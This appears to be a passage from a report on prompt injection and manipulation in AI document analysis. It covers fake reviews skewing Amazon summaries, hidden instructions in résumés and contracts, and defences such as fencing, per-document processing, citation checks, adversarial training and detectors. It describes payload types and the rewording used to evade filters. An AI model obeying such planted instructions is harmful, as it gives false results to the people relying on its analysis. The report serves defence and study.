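Sellers can also distort an AI summary of customer reviews by posting fake reviews, without writing any instructions to the AI. Amazon introduced AI summaries of its reviews in August 2023. That month, in Marketplace's *Can AI product review summaries help us make better purchase decisions?* (2023), the marketing professor Brett Hollenbeck predicted that sellers would immediately try to manipulate the summaries this way.

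In *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching (2026) examined whether Amazon's AI summaries give fake reviews too much weight. Their argument depends on how Amazon makes a summary. Software first finds themes that many reviews mention, such as battery life. It then judges whether the reviews that mention each theme are positive or negative about it, and a small language model turns the results into a paragraph. A review that mentions none of the chosen themes doesn't affect the summary's tone.

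People paid to praise a product tend to list general advantages, so their reviews resemble one another, while genuine customers more often describe individual experiences. Software that looks for common themes will therefore select many from the fake reviews.

As an invented example, suppose a product has 20 fake reviews that mention four common themes each and 180 genuine ones that mention 1.5 each on average. The fake reviews make up 10% of all reviews, but their share of the mentions is

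(20 × 4) / (20 × 4 + 180 × 1.5) = 80 / 350 = 23%

Suppose also that all the mentions in fake reviews are positive, compared with 60% of those in genuine ones. If every review counted equally, the fake reviews would raise the positive share from 60% to 64%. If every mention counted equally, they would raise it to 69%, an increase more than twice as large.

Zhai and Ching used older Amazon reviews to test whether fake reviews really are more alike. They classified a five-star review as fake if earlier research had found that the seller bought fake reviews and that the reviewer wrote them. They then grouped each product's reviews by theme, using a method common in keyword software.

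| | Fake reviews | All other reviews | Other five-star reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 61 words | 45 words | 40 words |
| Similarity to one another | 0.203 | 0.174 | 0.189 |
| Share that fit a common theme | 50.4% | 41.7% | 44.1% |

The differences are in the expected direction but much smaller than in the invented example. If 10% of a product's reviews were fake and these percentages applied, the fake reviews would make up about 12% of the reviews that fit a theme, not 23%. This calculation ignores length, but a longer review can mention several themes and so count several times.

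### Tone and sales on Amazon

Zhai and Ching then studied the summaries on Amazon's website. In September 2025 they collected data on 16,921 products from the results of 163 popular searches. They could not tell which of the current reviews were fake, so they used two indirect signs. The first was whether Amazon sold the product itself, as it did for about 30% of the sample, because earlier research had found that Amazon hardly ever buys fake reviews for these products. The second was the product's grade from RateBud, a commercial website that rates the credibility of a product's reviews. They treated a grade of C or lower as suspicious.

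Amazon shows how many reviews mention each theme. The themes selected for the summary averaged 0.74 mentions per review for suspicious products and 0.40 for other products. The average was 0.45 for products from other sellers and 0.33 for those sold by Amazon. Zhai and Ching describe these figures as the share of reviews that the summary represents, but they count a review once for each theme it mentions, so the true share is probably lower.

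To compare tone, the researchers had GPT-4.1 estimate how many stars a shopper would expect after reading each summary paragraph. They compared products on the same page of search results and adjusted for product category, number of reviews and distribution of star ratings. Among products not sold by Amazon, the estimates were about 0.09 stars higher for suspicious products than for the others. The estimates for products sold by Amazon were about 0.07 stars lower than those for other sellers' products.

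A tenth of a star matters on Amazon because ratings there are very close together. The middle half of the products had average ratings between 4.3 and 4.6, so 0.09 stars is nearly a third of that range.

Sellers usually refund the purchase to people who write fake reviews, so fake reviews cost more for expensive products. If fake reviews cause the difference between Amazon's products and the others, the difference should be smaller for expensive products, and it disappeared for those above $100. A lack of data probably does not explain this, since a quarter of the products cost $140 or more. However, expensive products may differ in other ways, such as how carefully their buyers write reviews.

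Zhai and Ching also compared daily sales ranks from 2022 to 2024, before and after Amazon introduced the summaries. The best-selling product in a category has rank 1, so a lower number is better. Relative to other products, the rank numbers of suspicious products fell by about 17% to 20%, for example from 10,000 to roughly 8,000. The rank numbers of products sold by Amazon rose by about 11%. The groups' ranks had not been diverging significantly in the months before the change.

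This is weaker evidence than the results on tone, because other things also changed after August 2023. Hollenbeck had pointed out that chatbots make fake reviews easier to write. Sellers who already bought fake reviews could therefore have gained sales by using more of them, even if nobody read the summaries. Zhai and Ching also chose the products from search results in 2025, which leaves out products that had failed by then.

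The RateBud grades are also a problem because they are based partly on the text of the reviews. If RateBud gives low grades to products whose reviews sound alike, those products will have more common themes almost by definition. The comparison with products sold by Amazon avoids this problem, but the products Amazon chooses to sell may differ from the rest for reasons unrelated to fake reviews.

Even so, the results on text, themes, tone and price all fit the same explanation and together make a good case that Amazon's summaries favour products with fake reviews. The study is also unusual in examining live summaries that shoppers see. Unlike the experiments with instructions in reviews, it does not concern prompt injection. Amazon's software works as its designers intended, and a detector for hidden instructions would not flag the reviews. Zhai and Ching warn that making the software more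 accurate at finding common themes would increase the bias.

### Whether a changed summary changes a purchase

Sales ranks cannot show whether shoppers acted on a summary. Alessa, Somane and colleagues tested this more directly in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025). According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or a language model's summaries of those reviews, then said whether they would buy the product.

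People who read summaries said they would buy in 83.7% of cases, compared with 52.3% for people who read the original reviews, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The university and the paper describe this as being 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is about 31 percentage points, a relative increase of 60%.

The researchers chose examples in which the summary had greatly changed the tone, such as from negative to positive. Such changes were rare in an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), which examined summaries of 1,000 Amazon reviews by each of four models. Between 1.4% and 2.2% of the summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6%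 to 7% of summaries by three of the models and 21% of those by the fourth.

An ordinary summary therefore has a much smaller effect on average. If 2% of summaries turned a negative review into a positive one, and each raised willingness to buy by 31 points, the average increase would be about 0.6 points. The more common shift from positive to neutral could offset this increase. Newer models may change the tone more often. In their reply to a peer reviewer, Alessa and colleagues reported a change of some kind in 26.5% of Amazon summaries by Gemma 3 and 27.8% by Qwen3, compared with about 15% for the two Llama models.

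The choice of extreme examples is less of a drawback for judging an attack, because someone who plants an instruction in a review wants this kind of large change. The experiment suggests that readers who see only the summary will often accept it. The evidence is still thin. The editor who handled the peer review called the purchase test a pilot study, and the participants said whether they would buy inexpensive products but spent no money. They also read summaries of single reviews, not of hundreds at once.

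### Documents that nobody has counted

There appears to be no published count of hidden or manipulative instructions in contracts, survey answers or support tickets. The closest figure for contracts is a by-product of tests by Heimann and colleagues, who searched 1,193 contracts for well-known attack phrases and found no real case. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 400, but this limit applies only to crude instructions.

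Many of those contracts were also final versions that companies had filed with a regulator. A party that wants to mislead the other side's software would put the instruction in a draft and could remove it before signing. A meaningful count would need the drafts that parties exchange during negotiations, which are usually confidential.

People usually type survey answers and support tickets into a plain text box, so researchers have no formatted page to compare with the extracted text. That comparison made the hidden skills in the résumés detectable. Without it, researchers would have to recognise an instruction by its wording alone, which existing detectors do poorly.

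The résumé figure is a poor substitute for these missing counts. An applicant can send the same file to hundreds of employers and loses little if one of them rejects it. A company that hides an instruction in a contract risks losing a valuable deal and perhaps being sued, but it may gain far more if the other side's software misses a clause. The rate for contracts could therefore be higher or lower than 1%.

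## What organisations that rely on automated analysis can do

An organisation can make hidden instructions less likely to work and limit the damage when they do, but no product prevents them entirely. David C tells security teams to plan for the risk that remains after every safeguard, and says a task may be unsuitable for a language model if the organisation cannot tolerate that risk. Willison notes in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that a 2024 report by NIST, the US standards agency, also found no foolproof protection.

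In August 2026 the security non-profit OWASP ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk in applications that use language models, for the third time in a row. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had counted only recorded incidents. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones become public. In document analysis, incidents may also go unrecorded because an organisation that receives a false summary with no visible fault doesn't know that it has an incident to report.

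OWASP advises developers to assume that the model will eventually follow an outsider's instruction, and to restrict what it may do and where its output may go. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, wants enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). David C mentions the rule that a model that reads an outsider's text should have no more privileges than the outsider. A program that only summarises reviews already follows this rule, but its summary can still be false. For such programs, the most important restriction is on which decisions people can base on the output before someone has checked it.

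### Marking document text as data

The software that assembles the prompt can put markers around the document and tell the model that everything between them is material to analyse, not instructions to follow. David C notes that Microsoft found such marking made injections harder, and that even simple tags can help.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) combines this with three filters for résumés. The software drops text that a browser would not display, then removes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, and then redacts phrases that address the evaluator. It puts the remaining text inside a fence, a pair of markers with a notice that the text between them is only data. It also deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé so an applicant cannot close the fence early.

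Barach tested this on 104 artificial documents, 72 of which contained a payload. Half the payloads used known wordings and half used paraphrases meant to get past the filter. An attack counted as successful if the applicant got a better result with the payload than with the same résumé without it.

| Stages in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Phrase redaction only | 61.1% |
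| Removal of undisplayed text only | 33.3% |
| All three filters, no fence | 16.7% |
| Fence only | 0% |
| All three filters and the fence | 0% |

The 0% does not measure how well a fence works, because no language model was tested. A short program acted as the screener, and Barach wrote it to obey instructions outside the fence and ignore those inside. Barach says that a real model would respect the fence only partly, but still concludes that separating the text protects better than filtering it. That conclusion depends on the same rule, so the experiment can't support it either. The figures for the filters are more informative. Even with all three in use, 12 of the 72 payloads still worked.

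*Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, by Akdemir and Levy for the job site Indeed, tested ten payloads on five OpenAI models in 2025. The models rated how well each résumé met an employer's criteria, from 0 (no evidence) to 4. The payloads included fake system tests, emotional appeals and a claim that the chief executive had already chosen the applicant. With 12 ways of writing the prompt and two answer formats, this made 1,200 experiments, each using the same 50 pairs of jobs and applicants and 485 criteria in total. An attack counted as successful if it significantly reduced the share of criteria rated 0.

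The table shows how often the attacks succeeded under six of the 12 prompts. For the right-hand column, the model also had to state whether the résumé contained an attempt at manipulation.

| How the prompt presented the résumé | Success rate | With the extra question |
|---|---|---|
| No tags, no warning | 54% | 34% |
| Tags only | 48% | 30% |
| Tags and an explanation of them | 30% | 14% |
| Tags and a warning that this applicant is cheating | 22% | 12% |
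| The same, with the warning right before and after the résumé | 12% | 12% |
| The same, in the user's message instead of a tool's result | 4% | 4% |

Tags alone stopped only three of the 27 attacks that had succeeded without them. The explanation and the warnings accounted for most of the reduction. In the last row, only two payloads succeeded, both on the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano. The choice of model also mattered. On o4-mini, at most one of the ten payloads succeeded with any prompt, while on GPT-4.1 mini the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the prompt.

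Payloads with a success rate of 0% may still have had an effect. Given 485 labels per run, about a third of them 0 at the start, and a correction for the large number of experiments, a payload counted as successful only if the share of 0 labels fell by roughly ten percentage points or more. Smaller gains for the applicant would have been missed.

The most effective warning also accuses every applicant of cheating, including the honest ones. Akdemir and Levy found that this accusation affected only o4-mini, which sometimes refused to answer. They did not check whether the warnings made the labels less accurate overall, or write new payloads to defeat the best prompt. NIST recommends adapting tests to each new system, because a system that resists known attacks may still fail against others.

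Marking is worth doing anyway, because it costs so little. Barach's fence and notice add about 55 tokens per document.

### One answer per document

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* recommends a stronger form of separation, called map-reduce. A model reads each document separately and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The software then combines the answers, preferably with ordinary code. If it uses a second model for this step, that model receives only those answers.

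Suppose a shop has 200 reviews of a toaster. For each review, a model chooses one of eight topics from a list and marks the customer's opinion as positive, neutral or negative. The software rejects any other answer, counts the valid ones and reports, for example, that 30% of customers complained about the timer. As with the survey answers that a model categorised one at a time, a payload can falsify only its own review's entry. With *k* injected reviews among *n*, the share of any answer can change by at most

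*k* / *n*

To cut the share of timer complaints from 30% to 20%, an attacker would therefore have to falsify the entries of 20 customers who had complained. An outsider who can only add reviews would need 100 new ones without that complaint. Ordinary fake reviews would have the same effect, so hiding instructions in them would give the attacker no advantage.

This protection works only if the combining step reads no free text. Suppose the shop adds a field for a short reason and uses a second model to summarise the 200 reasons. A payload could make the first model copy an instruction into that field, and the second model would then read it along with the other reasons.

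Number fields need limits too. If 199 customers report a delivery delay of three days and one injected entry is 10,000, the average becomes 53 days. The software can reject impossible values or use the median, which would still be three days.

This protection removes nuance from the shop's analysis. A customer may write that the toaster works well but its cord gets hot after ten minutes. If the list has no topic for safety, the software may record a positive review about performance and lose the warning about the cord. Fixed topics also lose sarcasm and the reasons behind a complaint. *Design Patterns* suggests asking a model to propose the topics first. The model should base them on the product type, not the reviews, because a payload in the reviews could influence the list.

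An "other" category can recover some of what is lost if an employee reads the reviews in it when it grows. The software can also show the manager a few randomly chosen reviews for each topic, in the customers' own words. If one of these contains a payload, the manager sees a strange review from one customer rather than a false statement about all customers.

Processing each review separately also uses more tokens, because the software repeats its instructions each time. With 300 tokens of instructions and 70 tokens per review, one joint prompt for 200 reviews uses about 14,300 tokens, while 200 separate prompts use 74,000.

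A manager who wants a prose summary can still get one. In the paper's résumé example, a model that never sees the résumés writes a sentence with blanks, such as "The best applicant has ___ more years of experience than the others." Other models each read one résumé and extract the years of experience, and code fills in the blanks. An applicant can still lie about their experience or trick the model that reads their résumé, but cannot add a sentence about a rival.

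Separating documents doesn't help with a contract, because the opposing party wrote all of it. The software could instead divide the contract into passages, ask a model whether each one contains a service-level commitment, and report "yes" if any answer is yes. A hidden instruction on page 40 could no longer conceal a commitment on page 12. The drafter would have to put the instruction in the same passage as the commitment, where a lawyer checking that passage is more likely to notice it. But contract clauses modify one another, and a model that reads page 12 alone may report a commitment that page 30 cancels, so someone still has to read the relevant clauses together.

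A fixed format also does not make an answer true, as the experiments with templates for log summaries showed.

### Checking the cited passages

The software can also require the model to quote a passage for every finding. Ordinary code then checks that each quotation appears in the source text, which exposes invented evidence with very little computation.

The code should look for the quotation in the text visible on the page, not in the extracted text. In Gibney's email test, the extracted text contained the false invoice amount, so a search there would have confirmed it. Checking the displayed email would have shown that the recipient could not see the amount.

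A quotation that appears in the source may still not support the finding, so a person or a separate model has to compare the two. *Design Patterns* points out that this takes the reader time. The reader may also have to count the citations to see whether one customer or a hundred mentioned a drawback. Attackers can study which snippets the system tends to quote and write reviews to match.

Omissions are a greater weakness, because quotations can show why the software recommended a product but not why it left out the others. If the software answers "no" to the question about service levels, it has no passage to quote. For such answers, a plain text search for terms like "uptime" or "service credit" is a useful second check, because a search program cannot follow hidden instructions. The search will miss unusual wordings, but a match in a contract for which the model answered "no" is a good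 reason to read the clause.

### Training models to resist

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer with and without a payload. Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) did this in *SafeReview* with DeepReviewer-14B, a model that reviews scientific papers. They trained a small attacking model to write passages of eight to 12 sentences that raised the reviewer's ratings, then trained the reviewer to prefer its review of the clean paper over its review of the altered one. They repeated these steps, training the attacker against the improved reviewer each time. They trained on 500 papers from one conference and tested on 1,286 from another.

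The table shows the model's acceptance rate for papers that the conference rejected. The attacks came from two versions of the attacking model.

| Reviewer | No attack | Smaller attacker | Larger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.1% | 48.3% | 56.4% |
| Trained once against the attacks | – | 40.5% | 46.6% |
| SafeReview | 29.5% | 38.2% | 45.3% |

The smaller attacker raised the original model's rate by 18.2 percentage points, and the training removed 10.1 of them. Most of that reduction came from the first round. The repeated contest between the two models, which is the paper's main idea, added only 2.3 points to the reduction against the smaller attacker and 1.3 against the larger one. In one comparison, an instruction to ignore injections lowered the rate to 43.6% without any training, while SafeReview lowered it to 38.2%.

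The training did not make the reviewer worse on clean papers. It wrongly rejected 36.7% of the accepted papers, compared with 45.9% before training. But under the smaller attacker, it wrongly rejected more good papers than before (33.7% compared with 25.9%), partly because the attack no longer raised their ratings as much.

Most organisations can't use this method directly, because they rent a closed model and can't retrain it. They depend on what the developer has done, and the results vary widely. When Xin and colleagues used their attacker on commercial models, the share of wrongly accepted papers rose from 19.9% to 84.1% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 32.7% to 51.6% on GPT-5.4. An organisation can at least compare models on its own task before choosing one, since a model that resists attacks in one task may not resist them in another, as Claude Haiku's results with papers and emails showed.

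### What people should read

Human review protects against a falsified result only if the reviewer reads the document, not just the summary. *Design Patterns* also warns that tired or overloaded people approve things they should have stopped.

Few organisations can read everything again, so they may check a random sample. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents contain payloads and an employee reads 300 documents chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one payload is about 95%, if the employee recognises it. The sample is therefore a good way to detect a problem, but it would contain only about three of the 100 payloads, so the results for the other 97 documents could still be false. If only ten documents contained payloads, the chance of finding at least one would fall to about 26%.

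Checking a sample by hand suits large collections in which no single document matters much, such as customer comments. For a valuable contract or a court filing, a person needs to read the original, or at least the parts that bear on the decision. The organisation can save effort by concentrating on the results an attacker would want. When a supplier reviews a customer's contract, for example, a false "no issues" is more dangerous than a false warning, because a warning makes somebody look at the clause.

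This approach works less well in recruitment. Recruiters read the résumés of the applicants they invite, so they may catch a weak applicant whom a hidden instruction has moved to the top. They don't normally read the résumé of the applicant who dropped off the shortlist as a result. To find such applicants, they would have to include some rejected résumés in the sample.

### How many alarms are false

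An injection detector can reduce how much people have to read, but its alarms are less reliable than its accuracy suggests. If 100 of 10,000 documents contain hidden instructions, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents will flag 90 injected documents and 99 harmless ones. More than half of its 189 alarms will be false.

In general, if *p* is the share of injected documents, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

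*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With the same detector and 10,000 documents, the result depends heavily on how common payloads are:

| Injected documents | True alarms | False alarms | Payloads missed | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 100 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 10 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 1 | 8% |

The 1% row is close to the rate of hidden text of any kind in the hireEZ résumés. Explicit commands were much rarer, so an employer concerned only about commands should expect figures closer to the bottom row.

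Even a detector with many false alarms can save a lot of work. If checking a document takes ten minutes, checking the 189 flagged documents in the middle row takes about 32 hours, while checking the whole collection takes almost 1,700. Only 0.1% of the documents without an alarm contain a payload, compared with 1% of the whole collection. The organisation still should not treat those documents as safe, because the ten missed payloads may be the most carefully written.

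The false positive rate is hard to know in advance. Barach's detector raised no false alarms on 32 clean résumés, but with a test that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. At that rate, the 9,900 harmless documents would produce nearly 900 false alarms. An organisation should measure the rate on several hundred of its own documents before it decides how many people it needs to check the alarms.

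Recall also depends on how the attacker words the payload and whether it is hidden. Barach's detector caught all 36 payloads with known wordings and 32 of the 36 paraphrases. The four it missed were visible on the page. Barach calls this a dilemma for the attacker, who can avoid the phrase search by rewording the payload, but can avoid the hidden-text search only by letting the recruiter see it. The argument is convincing for a two-page résumé but weaker for a long contract, where an attacker has less need to hide the payload.

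### What to do with a flagged document

The simplest response is to reject every flagged document, but this can do more harm than the payload. Xin and colleagues tested this rule on papers to which they had added payloads, using the detector PromptGuard 2. The system accepted only 10.6% of the bad papers but rejected 88.1% of the good ones. The detector may have been right to flag many of these papers, but the rule wrongly treated a payload as proof that a paper was bad.

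The sender may also be innocent, since hidden text can come from a template or scanning software. Akdemir and Levy mention that a job-seeking tool may add an instruction to a résumé without the applicant's permission. In their own application, they would rather make the payload ineffective than punish the applicant. Barach notes that unusual formatting often depends on the templates and tools people can get, so false alarms may affect some groups of applicants more than others. Automatic rejection would also let saboteurs get a rival's document thrown out by planting a clumsy payload in it.

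Another option is to leave the text in place and warn the model about it. Indeed's results suggest that warnings help, but Claude Opus's reaction in Paeng's earbud experiment is a reason for caution, because a warning can make the result too harsh instead of too favourable.

It seems better to remove the flagged passage before the analysis, keep the original file, and show the passage to a person. The organisation then has a nearly clean copy and can test whether the passage changed the result. If it didn't, the person can deal with the sender's conduct without correcting the result. This doesn't work for a passage that may be a genuine contract term, because removing it would change the contract, so a lawyer has to read it in context.

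The next step after finding a hidden instruction depends on who sent the document. A recruiter can ask the applicant for a new file and an explanation. A company negotiating a contract can ask the other side to explain the passage and delete it. There is usually nobody to ask about an anonymous product review, so the shop may have to leave the review out of the count and record why. The shop should check that these exclusions do not remove complaints more often than praise.

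### Who answers for a false result

The person who wrote the hidden text is the obvious one to hold responsible, but fake-review laws cover only some cases. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since 21 October 2024 prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews attributed to people who do not exist or never used the product. The UK has banned fake reviews since 6 April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. EU law has prohibited traders from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews since 28 May 2022.

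A competitor who poses as a customer to plant an instruction breaks these rules because the review is fake. A real customer who describes a real purchase and adds an instruction to make the complaint look urgent probably does not break them, because the rules mainly concern whether the experience is genuine, not what the text does to a language model. A seller who hides an instruction in its own product description has not written a review, so a regulator would have to rely on the general bans on misleading practices.

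The organisation that relied on the result may also be responsible. Under the UK act, a shop that publishes reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fake ones off its site. It must also not publish information derived from reviews in a misleading way, and such information would seem to include an AI summary. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A shop with a falsified summary therefore could not simply blame the reviewer. It would have to show what it had done to prevent the falsification, and separate processing would be good evidence. A company that uses customer feedback only for its own planning has no such duty to shoppers and mostly bears the loss itself.

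A party that signs a contract is usually bound by its terms, whatever its software reported. The supplier in the service-level example would owe the penalties even if hidden instructions had made the model answer "no", unless it could prove fraud or had another ground for escaping the contract. The supplier could protect itself by having the other side guarantee in the contract that none of the drafts contained hidden text or instructions to AI systems. It would then have to prove that the text was there and what loss it caused, but not that anyone meant to deceive.

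Lawyers have a professional duty to check the results. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, says that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to read every one if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. This is sensible for ordinary mistakes, which should be about as common in the remaining contracts as in the tested ones. But a tool that is accurate on 50 harmless contracts can still fail on one with hidden instructions. Contracts drafted by an opponent therefore need more checking than the example suggests.

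The EU's AI Act places duties on suppliers of high-risk systems, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law. Customer-feedback analysis and a company's own contract review generally don't count as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs, and where appropriate the supplier must take measures against inputs designed to make the model err. The article does not mention prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in a résumé fits that description well. Article 15 does not require perfect protection, which no supplier could offer.

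Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to recruitment and court systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so organisations should check the current legal text before they rely on either date. The Act also requires the employer or court that uses such a system to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

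For other uses, the supplier's responsibility depends mostly on its contract with the customer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software put on the market after 9 December 2026 as a product. But it compensates individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost data, and doesn't cover a company's losses from a bad deal.

A customer should settle some technical points before signing with a supplier. The contract can require the supplier to state whether the model receives page images, extracted text or both, and to announce any change, since the same model can be vulnerable through one service and not through another. It can also require logs. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. The customer can use the full input to find the payload later, remove it and rerun the analysis, and may also need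 it to tell whether the author's text or the supplier's model caused the false result.
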